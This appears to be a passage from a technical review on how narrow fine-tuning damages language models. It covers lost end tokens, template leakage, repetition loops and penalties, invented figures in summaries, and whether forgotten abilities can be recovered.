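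These six models learned to imitate long answers written by others. Adding them to the other 60 lowers the correlation between answer length and accuracy from 0.81 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and from 0.84 to 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard, but raises it slightly on IFEval, to 0.80. Length still predicts accuracy well on all three benchmarks.

The same pattern holds among replies of similar length. On BIG-Bench Hard, models after ordinary fine-tuning failed about 58% of the questions that the initial models had answered correctly. Among replies within 80–125% of the original length, the failure rate was 27% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11% after training with InstructReplay. The gap was larger on IFEval (43% against 10%) and MATH-500 (41% against 7%), but the 43% and 41% are based on only 28 and 17 replies, because few replies kept their length after ordinary fine-tuning.

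The drop from 58% to 27% may overstate the benefit of keeping answers at their original length, because the questions a fine-tuned model still answers in full may be easier. Still, shortening probably causes some of the damage, at least in mathematics and reasoning. A model can use each written step to produce the next, and a 42-word solution leaves out most of the steps in a 242-word one. Making a fine-tuned model write longer answers might therefore recover some accuracy, but the 27% failure rate at near-original length suggests that much of the damage would remain.

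## Why does the model run past its answer and print template tokens?

Some fine-tuned models answer correctly and then keep writing, even though the initial model stopped where it should. They add an unrequested explanation, invent and answer a new question, or print pieces of the chat template. Forgetting can cause this, but so can a mistake in the code that prepares the training data or runs the fine-tuned model. It makes sense to rule out mistakes first because they have a definite fix, while reducing forgetting usually means changing the training method.

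*Model broken after fine tuning*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a typical case. A user trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples that turn a radiologist's findings into a short conclusion. The user trained with QLoRA for one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The fine-tuned model wrote a plausible conclusion, but then printed a garbled copy of the marker that opens a user's turn in Mistral's template, introduced itself as an assistant, and explained the conclusion at length.

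### How a reply ends

The program running the model ends a reply when the model emits a token on its list of end tokens, or when the reply reaches a fixed length limit. If the model stops after each sentence with probability $s$, replies average $1/s$ sentences, so a fall in $s$ from 0.9 to 0.2 lengthens them from about 1.1 sentences to 5. The share of replies that continue past the first sentence rises from one in ten to four in five. As $s$ approaches zero, nearly every reply runs to the limit, often repeating itself.

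A reply therefore ends properly only if the model has learned in training to emit an end token there, the prompt resembles the training prompts, and the program recognises the token the model emits. Each fault below breaks one of these conditions or makes the effect of a broken condition more noticeable.

### The padding token hides the end token

Examples in a batch differ in length, so the software extends the shorter ones with a padding token. Each position also has a label, which is either the token the model should predict there or −100, which excludes the position from the loss. Padding positions should have the label −100.

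Some models have no padding token, and people often use the end token in its place. Suppose the answer is "Paris." and the batch needs two positions of padding. Code that finds padding by looking for the padding token will also remove the real end token from the loss:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Paris | . | end | end (padding) | end (padding) |
| Correct label | Paris | . | end | −100 | −100 |
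| Faulty label | Paris | . | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Training normally lowers the end token's score wherever the training answer continues and raises it where the answer ends. When the last position is masked, training only lowers the score, and it does so most strongly after a full stop, where the initial model was most likely to end its reply.

One-sentence answers are different because their only sentence ending is the masked one, so training barely changes what the initial model does at that point. The model learns to give the short answer but may then explain it, as it would have done before fine-tuning. A faulty reply to the question about France might begin "Paris. Paris is the largest city in France and lies on the Seine." The explanation after the radiology conclusion fits this pattern.

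Whether this fault occurs depends on the software. In Transformers, Hugging Face's general library, the standard function for building batches copies the input to the labels and ignores padding tokens, according to the *Data Collator* documentation. In *Data collator removing eos token*, a user who had set the padding and end tokens to be the same reports that the function masked the end token too. An older version of the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's more specialised fine-tuning library, warned users to keep the two tokens different.

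According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation for TRL 1.12, the current trainer still uses the end token as padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. This should be harmless because TRL now masks padding by position. The 2025 code of Hugging Face's *sft trainer* pads the labels separately with −100 after the end of each example, so the real end token keeps its label. The fault can still occur if someone uses TRL with the Transformers function or runs an old script with an old version.

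Current TRL can lose the end token in other ways. By default it keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, so longer examples lose their end token. The reasoning traces that Do and colleagues used have a median length of 1,480 tokens, so at least half of them would be cut. A custom chat template can also leave the closing marker out of the loss. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* documentation describes corrected templates for several model families. The one for LFM2 includes the closing marker in the loss so that the model learns to stop on it.

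Turning a training batch back into text shows which tokens the model is trained to produce. *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a forum thread from May 2026, contains a short function that takes one batch from the trainer, keeps the tokens whose label isn't −100, and converts them to text with special tokens visible. The last token should be the end token, both in a typical example and in the longest one.

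You won't see this problem in the loss. Suppose the end token is included in the loss, and its probability after a 30-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Its contribution rises from 0.105 to 1.609, which adds only about 0.05 to the average over the answer. If its label is −100, the token is excluded and the change adds nothing. Held-out loss normally uses the same labels, so it misses the problem too.

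### What happens to a score when training masks the end token

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, give the clearest evidence that masking the end token can do serious damage. They continued pretraining a model on 200 billion more tokens. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell on BIG-Bench Hard from 47.3% to 25.1%. They traced the drop to their training code, which left the end token between documents out of the loss. That token made up only 0.1% of the training text. When they repeated the run with the end token in the loss and changed nothing else, the model scored 66.4% on BIG-Bench Hard.

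The table covers the 5,545 questions in that benchmark whose answers come from a fixed set of options. Accuracy is the product of the first two rows.

| | Before | After, end token masked | After, end token in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer begins with the correct one | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Share of these that the test accepted | 99.8% | 37.3% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy | 50.3% | 25.9% | 69.1% |

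The model with the masked end token found the right answer as often as the repaired one, but then wrote an average of 394 more characters, and the test rejected most of these replies. About 60% of the overruns began with the marker that opens a web page in the training data. In one, the model wrote "Yes." and then that marker, a web address and the heading of a page about calculating expected returns. The mask must have caused the difference, because nothing else differed between the two runs. But these were pretraining runs, far longer than a narrow fine-tuning run. A few hundred steps with the same mistake would probably do less damage to a chat model that already stops well.

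### The loss covers the prompt

Supervised fine-tuning usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, but in TRL this depends on the dataset's format. If each example has separate prompt and completion fields, the loss covers only the completion. If each example is one block of text or a list of messages, the loss by default covers everything, including the user's question and the template tokens. The May 2026 thread began when a user with a list-of-messages dataset printed the labels and found that the software had masked none of the question.

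A model trained on prompts learns to write them, and it quickly learns to give high probability to the template tokens and any fixed wording where they appear, because they are the same in every example. In multi-turn training conversations, a user turn also comes directly after the assistant's, and the assistant shouldn't write that continuation.

This may go unnoticed as long as the model emits its end token and the program stops there. If stopping fails for some other reason, the model is likely to continue with what it was trained to produce, which is the marker that opens a user's turn and then a question like those in the dataset. The Mistral script made both problems possible. It stored each example as one block of text, markers included, and set the padding token to the end token if the tokenizer had none. TRL versions from around January 2024 used the general Transformers function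 by default, so a version from then would have masked the end token and trained the model on the marker. The run also had only about 62 steps, at a fifth of the learning rate that Riemer and colleagues used. A setup fault is therefore a more likely explanation than forgetting, though only a second run with corrected labels could confirm it.

*AuditBench* (2026) measured what happens when user turns get into the training targets. Some of its models were trained with KTO, a method that uses replies marked as good or bad, and a few of the "good" replies were actually user messages. In the worst affected model, 66.3% of replies in a follow-up test contained an invented user turn. After the researchers corrected the data, the figure was 0.6%, and on inspection these cases were false alarms. A comparison model trained with supervised fine-tuning produced no invented turns. KTO differs from ordinary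 narrow fine-tuning, but the result shows that a fault in the data can be enough to make a model run past its answer.

The same printout of trained tokens shows this fault. It should begin with the answer, or with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and should not include the user's question. The simplest fix is to store prompts and completions separately. For data that stays in message form, TRL has the `assistant_only_loss` setting, which needs a template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. If a formatting function joins the prompt and answer into one string, the trainer can no longer tell them apart.

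### Training and use follow different templates

Fine-tuning teaches the model to stop after a particular kind of token sequence. If prompts are formatted differently when people use the model, it may not stop at the end of its answer. These differences can be hard to see. For example, the template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct inserts a system message ("You are a helpful assistant.") when the user supplies none, so a prompt typed by hand without that message doesn't match the template. The tokenizer can also add a second start token to text that already includes one.

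In *Over-generation issues*, the user jurgiraud reports fine-tuning TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model, on scientific sentences in English and French. The training and validation losses looked very good, but the fine-tuned model overran its answer on every input. Given a sentence about gene deletion, it translated the sentence correctly, repeated the translation, and then invented new sentence pairs about the effects of medication on vitamin D, labelled "English:" and "French:". The training example in the post uses the labels "Source:" and "Target:", while the test prompt uses "English:" and "French:". That mismatch could explain some of the overrun, but the script also cut examples to 162 tokens, which would remove the end marker from long ones. A maintainer of the model replied that such overruns can have many causes and that some are normal for these models, and the thread ends without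 a diagnosis.

A smaller model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Base, shows the same pattern. A user reported on GitHub that they had trained it on about 206,000 question-answer pairs. On a multiple-choice test in Chinese, it gave the correct letter, then wrote and answered four more questions. Each new question began with "Human:" and each answer with "Assistant:". A maintainer of the training software suspected the template was the cause and recommended using Qwen's own.

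Template wording can matter even when the model stops properly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 19.5 points lower on one set of questions when trained on the worst of several prompt templates than when trained on the first. Training on several templates narrowed the gap between the best and worst. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether the models ran on.

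You can check for a mismatch by building the same prompt with both the training code and the code that serves the model, then comparing the results token by token up to the start of the answer. The two prompts should be identical. You can also run the model on the prompt built with the training code. If it stops properly there but runs past its answer in normal use, the prompt is the problem and the weights are probably fine.

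### The tokenizer and the generation settings name different end tokens

A model's end token appears in the chat template, the tokenizer's settings, and the list that the generating program uses. The tokens listed there can differ, especially when someone turns a base model into a chat model. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens of several model families. The Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters have only a general end-of-text token, and their chat versions add an end-of-turn token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has one end token in its base version and three in its chat version.

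A Qwen base model fine-tuned with the chat template ends its answer, such as "Paris.", with the end-of-turn token. If the program running the model stops only at the end-of-text token, the model continues with another turn. Programs usually hide special tokens, so the visible reply might be "Paris." followed by the stray word "user" and a question about Germany. Hugging Face warns about this in the trainer's documentation and, for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, tells users to set TRL's `eos_token` option to the end-of-turn token.

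Printing the raw output with special tokens visible shows whether the model ended its turn. If the end-of-turn token appears right after the answer, it did, and adding that token to the program's list of stop tokens fixes the problem without retraining. Adding a stopping rule can also hide a fault, as cutting text at "Human:" would have done for the Qwen model.

Yang and colleagues studied end-token disagreement in on-policy distillation, a different kind of training. A small student model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model scores each token of it. Their main student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was the chat model Qwen3-4B, both on mathematics problems. For each token $y$ that the student writes, the training signal is

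$$A = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y)$$

and a negative value makes the student less likely to write that token again. The student usually stopped with the end-of-text token, but the teacher preferred the end-of-turn token. Suppose the student gives its own token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.001. Then $A$ is −6.7, so the student learns not to stop, even if the teacher would have stopped at the same point with the other token. In the experiment, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and its answers grew until many hit the length limit.

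Adding the end-of-turn token to the program's list hardly changed the result, because the student gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and almost never wrote it. Adding up the probabilities of all the end tokens before computing $A$ helped much more. In the example, if the teacher gives 0.9 to its own end token, its total is 0.901 and $A$ becomes +0.12, which encourages stopping. The same correction greatly reduced the growth in length for 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models.

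Supervised fine-tuning shouldn't get stuck in this way, because the end token is part of the training answer. Even if the model gives it a probability of 10⁻¹¹, training pushes the model towards it at full strength. Once the model has learned the new token, adding it to the program's list of end tokens should be enough. But in the distillation results, the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 list the same two end tokens and give the higher probability to different ones. Comparing settings files can miss this difference, but reading the probability of each end token at the end of a few answers will find it.

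### When running on counts as forgetting

Running past the answer counts as forgetting when a correctly built training run weakens the initial model's tendency to stop, so the first step is to test the initial model. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model that, before any fine-tuning, answered a law-exam question and then invented more questions until it reached the length limit. Fine-tuning reduced the problem, but someone who tested only the fine-tuned model might have blamed the remaining cases on the training.

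A correctly set up fine-tuning run can teach a model to stop in the right place. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters filled gaps in code. Before fine-tuning, cutting each output to the right number of lines raised the share of exact matches by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. After training on completions that ended exactly where the gap did, cutting the outputs added only 0.7 and 0.4 points. Rescoring shortened outputs is an easy test for other tasks too, since it separates wrong answers from right answers with extra text.

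The length of the training answers is another clue. Shi and colleagues' models became much briefer after training on answers of about 30 tokens, as expected when the end token works. A model that writes pages after training on one-sentence answers is therefore more likely to have a fault in its setup, but long training answers can lower the end token's probability even in a correct run. The endless outputs that Do and colleagues saw at a high learning rate may be real forgetting. Their models gave usable answers at a tenth of that rate, so a wrong template or end token is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also saw outputs grow longer late in a distillation run with K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, and end-token disagreement couldn't explain the growth.

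Once the checks above find no fault, the loss of the habit itself is measurable. Take general prompts that the initial model answered and stopped on properly, and feed both models the prompt $x$ and the initial model's answer $y$ without its end token. Then add up the probabilities of all the end tokens in the set $E$:

$$s = \sum_{e \in E} p_\theta(e \mid x, y)$$

If $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the model has forgotten when to stop. Because $s$ is a sum over the end tokens, a harmless switch from one end token to another doesn't count as a loss.

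No published study seems to have measured how often narrow supervised fine-tuning makes a model print template tokens when the setup is correct. The nearest metric is in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026), which defines leakage as the share of replies containing at least one marker from a list. Its markers are traces of step-by-step reasoning, such as "Step 1:", and the leaks come from merging adapters. The same count could be used for template tokens, comparing the fine-tuned model with the initial one. User reports show that leakage happens, but until someone makes that comparison for a correctly built run, we can't tell how much of it is due to forgetting.

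## Why does the model repeat itself and phrases from its training data?

A model that doesn't emit its end token keeps writing, often repeating its last sentence until it reaches the length limit. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model put the same learned phrase into different replies where it doesn't belong. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports both faults in versions of the same 7-billion-parameter chat model, after two training runs that differed only in the number of examples.

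### Measuring repetition

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The repetition rate, rep-n, is the share of n-grams in a text that have already occurred in it. For a text of $L$ words with $U_n$ different n-grams,

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{U_n}{L - n + 1}$$

where $L - n + 1$ is the number of all n-grams. "The cat sat the cat sat" has six words and therefore five pairs: the cat, cat sat, sat the, the cat, cat sat. Three of them are different, so rep-2 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Ordinary text has some repetition too, but a five-word sentence written 100 times in a row has a rep-2 of 0.99.

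Fine-tuning changes the length of a model's replies, which makes repetition hard to compare because longer texts offer more chances to repeat. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three measures of looping and found that all of them mostly tracked length. By one measure, a fine-tuned model looped 29 times less than the initial model, but the difference came entirely from length. Dividing by length didn't solve the problem. A fairer comparison cuts both models' replies to the same number of words and leaves out any shorter replies.

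The measured rate of repetition also depends on what counts as repetition. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46% of one model's answers contained a repeated 8-gram, but only 4–6% contained a loop or a repeated whole sentence.

### How a loop sustains itself

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this self-reinforcement and shows that the probability of a word in a repeated sentence rises almost steadily with the number of earlier copies. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This helps a model reuse a name or a variable, but in a loop it leads the model to copy the repeated text again.

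The probability that the model writes another copy of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a ten-token sentence with each token at 0.9, this is 0.35. If that probability stayed the same after each copy, the model would write about 0.5 more copies on average. At 0.99 per token, the probability of another copy is 0.90 and the average is about nine more copies. At 0.999, the average is about a hundred.

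In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured these probabilities in eleven chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding them sentences repeated up to 200 times. Whether a model can get out of a loop depends on how the program picks tokens. Under greedy decoding, the loop never ends once every token in it is the most likely at its position, even if that token has a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely has 0.3. Top-p sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens that together reach a total probability of $p$. With the common setting of $p = 0.9$, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate. Half of the sentences reached that point at every position within 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

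A model that samples from all tokens can always leave a loop, but it may reach the length limit first. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit in 59 of 360 attempts at structured output, such as tables and lists. When Chen and Wang let it sample from all tokens at the same temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, it looped to the limit 53 times. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, it did so 24 times.

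Loops may be easier to prevent than to stop once they start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that changing only the first two tokens where a loop began was often enough to avoid it. Fine-tuning that slightly changes the probabilities at such points could therefore start loops that the original model would have avoided.

### Is the cause in the data or in the network?

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why some models fall into loops much more often than others. Those models may learn to repeat from repetitive training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted each of five text collections by how repetitive the text was, measured by rep-2, then cut it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts repeated themselves more, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.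 Hiding repeated words from the model during training greatly reduced the effect, which is good evidence that the data was a cause.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model, on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on instructions they had built from Wikipedia text:

| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data (%) | Rep-2 of the output (%) | Rep-4 of the output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8 | 38.5 |
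| Alpaca | 5.5 | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10.3 | 54.1 | 36.8 |

The initial model repeated itself a lot, and fine-tuning on the less repetitive data removed most of that repetition. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, so rep-2 may not be the whole cause. People also usually start a narrow fine-tuning run from a chat model, which repeats itself less. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models. It describes severe looping as returning with reasoning models, whose training texts contain a lot of backtracking and second thoughts.

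A competing explanation is that the trained network itself causes the repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes research on individual neurons that become more active with each repetition and may sustain the loop. If networks differ in these neurons, two models trained on the same text could still loop at different rates.

Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) measured repetition in 17 pretrained models. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the likeliest next token, using only the last two tokens to predict it. Of 96 random starts per model, 37–80% ended with the model repeating one token forever in the four Pythia models, compared with 0–5% in the three GPT-Neo models, although both families were trained on The Pile, a large public text collection, and their sizes overlapped. Six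 of these seven models most often reached the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models stayed on it. The training data may therefore determine which token a model drifts toward, and the network may determine whether the model gets stuck on it.

The test is narrow, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. It uses no prompt or normal text, and adding nine tokens of context can change a model's result. It also compares finished models, so it can't refute an experiment that changed the data and observed the effect.

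In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to transcribe page images, using the same 39,680 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Their setup is closer to the situation here. They counted the test pages on which each model repeated itself until it hit the output limit. The last column shows the result after further training on preferred and rejected answers.

| Initial model | Before (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning, then preferences (%) |
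|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 4.0 |

There were 496 test pages, so one page is worth 0.2 points and some of these differences amount to two or three pages. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 3 looping pages to 16 after full fine-tuning, while the related 7-billion-parameter model improved on the same data. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't always cause loops, and predicting the outcome requires knowing the initial model as well as how repetitive the dataset is.

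### A finance model that looped and invented figures

Li and Liu trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the same chat model as in the radiology example, on synthetic finance tasks such as summarising a report or listing its risks. They used QLoRA with a rank of 8, batches of 16, one pass through the data, and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Models that Do and colleagues trained at the same learning rate generated so much text that requests timed out. One of Li and Liu's runs used 1,000 examples, or about 63 steps, and another used 3,500 of the same type, or about 219 steps.

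The model trained on 3,500 examples looped on all 27 synthetic inputs that Li and Liu inspected, repeating the same sentence pattern until it reached the output limit, mostly with correct figures from the source. On excerpts from real annual reports, it looped only occasionally when the excerpt contained no amounts of money and almost never when it did. They attribute the looping to overfitting on the sentence pattern, since the synthetic inputs closely resembled the training data. But it is odd that a model would fail to stop on the inputs where it had the most practice at stopping. Masking the end token in the training labels would also produce this result, and would do more damage in a longer run, so the labels are worth checking before attributing the problem to the quantity of data.

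After 1,000 examples, the model had a different problem. It put amounts of money into its summaries that weren't in the source. Li and Liu tested it on 240 texts and counted summaries with at least one invented amount in an explicit currency:

| Source text | Number of texts | Initial model | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Real, no amounts | 40 | 1 | 36 |
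| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 14 | 36 |

Overall, the rate rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. The counts in the table give slightly higher rates, 6.3% and 82.9%. In the initial model's 14 cases on real texts, the model had copied a correct amount and the detection software wrongly flagged the dollar sign. The fine-tuned model's count in that row may also include false alarms, but any amount in a summary of a text without amounts must be invented.

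In one excerpt, a company's data-centre revenue had risen by 142%. The initial model included that figure in its summary. The fine-tuned model left it out and gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the excerpt. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the fine-tuned model's summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%, but neither appeared in any of the initial model's summaries.

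Rep-n can't detect this repetition across replies, because each summary may mention the 3.3 billion dollars only once. Li and Liu recommend searching a model's outputs for recurring figures and treating as a warning any figure that appears in more than 10% of them, whatever the input.

They call the fault template injection, which is unrelated to chat templates. They believe the model memorised the amounts, but they haven't traced them to particular training examples. The model may instead have learned only that an amount belongs at that point in a summary. Greedy decoding, which they used throughout, would then pick the most likely digit each time and produce the same few amounts repeatedly. Figures such as 1011, 1033 and 1111 million and growth of 11% look more like sequences of likely digits than amounts memorised from real reports. Searching the training answers for these figures would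 settle the question.

The fine-tuned model habitually includes phrases from its training data because predicting them lowered the loss during training. If nearly every training summary mentions revenue, growth and cash flow, the model learns to mention them in every summary, and the data has few examples that would teach it to leave them out.

More data didn't remove the habit. The run with 3,500 examples had a lower rate of invented amounts, 64.6%, but partly because a model that keeps repeating one sentence has no room to invent anything. A run that combined the original 1,000 examples with 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations had a rate of 90.8%. Training on calculations alone raised the share of answers within 1% of the correct value from 0% to 32% on 50 arithmetic problems. But every one of those examples requires a number, so a model can't learn from them when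 to leave one out.

### Does the training domain show up in other subjects?

Li and Liu tested only finance texts, so their results don't show whether the model would bring up cash flow in a recipe. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects inside the network. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice.

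Researchers gave each fine-tuned model and the original model 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and compared their activations, the numbers that a network computes for each token. They took the average difference halfway through the network for the first five tokens, then used a method that translates activations into words to interpret it. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with money. Across the types of model they tested, 20–80% of the top words were relevant to the training domain.

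They also added a magnified copy of the activation difference while the model answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the finance model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the general topic of their training in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. With access to the activation differences, it succeeded in 91% of cases with five questions. A fine-tuned model's activations may therefore reflect its training domain in every conversation, even if its text seldom mentions it.

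Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme for every prompt. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the initial model's values. The loss on the training data rose in all three models. On unrelated web text, it fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the constant theme had been making those two worse at ordinary text. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations so much that any replacement disrupted them. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

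### What a repetition penalty can and cannot repair

Before picking each token, a program that uses a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. If the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.98 and all the alternatives are new words, subtracting 1 from its score lowers its probability to 0.95. Top-p sampling at 0.9 will still always pick it. Subtracting 2 lowers the probability to 0.87, so top-p sampling can pick another token and end the loop.

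A fixed penalty therefore works only until self-reinforcement outgrows it. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang measured, subtracting 1 from the score of every token that had already occurred left 77–100% of the repeated passages locked. A penalty that grew with each occurrence, counted over the whole text, left none locked. Limiting the count to the last 64 tokens, as is common, left 56–99% locked. The widely used multiplicative penalty divides positive scores by a number such as 1.1, so it takes 1.8 from a score of 20 but only 0.9 from a score of 10.

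Li and Liu suggest a repetition penalty for their looping model but didn't test one. It would probably break the loops, since the model repeats the same sentence pattern, but it wouldn't restore the model's tendency to stop. The model would continue with something else, which after this training could well be an invented amount. A penalty also can't prevent "USD 3.3 billion" from appearing once, because it affects only text that has already appeared. If the penalty also counts the prompt, it makes the model less likely to copy the correct amounts from the source.

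Repetition penalties can also damage good text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a multiplicative penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. The penalty also garbled refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a penalty that removed loops from an initial model and lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points, but lowered the accuracy of its fine-tuned version by 9.7 points. The fine-tuned model repeated phrases as part of its reasoning, so suppressing them removed some of that reasoning. A penalty could cause similar damage in a model that has learned a fixed report format, because the headings are supposed to recur.

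More selective penalties reduce the damage. DRY, which is popular with people who run models locally, penalises a token more heavily the longer the passage it would copy. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so it misses loops of short lines. It also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse expressions. Chen and Wang instead penalised a token according to how often it had already followed the same 24 tokens. Only one of 1,800 structured outputs then repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and accuracy in mathematics was the same as with the default settings.

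If a repetition penalty has too many drawbacks, more training is an alternative. In the preference stage of *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso and colleagues used looping outputs as rejected answers wherever they could, and loops became rarer in all five models. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B still looped on 1.4% of pages, more than twice its rate before any fine-tuning, and its transcription score fell from 0.819 to 0.793.

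## Are the lost abilities erased or only harder to reach?

A fine-tuned model that answers a request for a letter with one sentence may have lost the ability to write letters, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when asked. If the ability remains, a better prompt or a little more training could bring letters back, whereas a lost ability has to come from the initial model or from new training data.

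Some researchers argue that the lost abilities are only harder to reach, because fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt but leaves its skill at each task mostly intact. Others argue that the abilities are erased, because a network has limited capacity and, once full, must overwrite old information to store anything new.

### Guessing the task

A chat model has to work out from the prompt alone whether it should translate, summarise or write a letter. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats a model's prediction as an average over the tasks the prompt might pose. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and possible tasks $\tau$,

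$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, \tau)$$

where $p(\tau \mid x)$ is the model's guess about the task and $p(y \mid x, \tau)$ describes how it answers once it has settled on that task.

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model responds to a prompt by attempting a letter with probability 0.95 and a one-sentence answer with probability 0.05, and that 80% of the letters it attempts are acceptable. It then produces an acceptable letter with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Fine-tuning on a thousand one-sentence answers might shift the first two probabilities to 0.10 and 0.90. The probability of an acceptable letter falls to 0.08, although 80% of attempted letters are still acceptable. Rewording the prompt so that the model attempts a letter with probability 0.60 raises the result to 0.48. But if fine-tuning had cut the share of acceptable letters from 80% to 10%, no rewording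 could raise the result above 0.1.

A narrow dataset pushes the guess hard because all its examples pose the same task.

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan applied this idea to forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. By the formula above, rewording should work best when the new prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data but still calls for the same skill. The small change in MMLU scores that Shi and colleagues found is also consistent with the formula, since a likelihood-scored test hardly depends on the model's choice of task.

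### The answer format comes first

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The only answers in the data were "True" and "False". After 300 steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of those two words, even though each prompt included an example of a trivia answer. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

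They call this format specialisation. To see when it happens, they shuffled the labels in a copy of the dataset, so that the model could learn only that answers are "True" or "False". At the first step, the gradients on the shuffled and real data pointed in almost exactly the same direction (a cosine similarity near 1). After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. The model therefore learned the answer format first and how to judge the sentences later.

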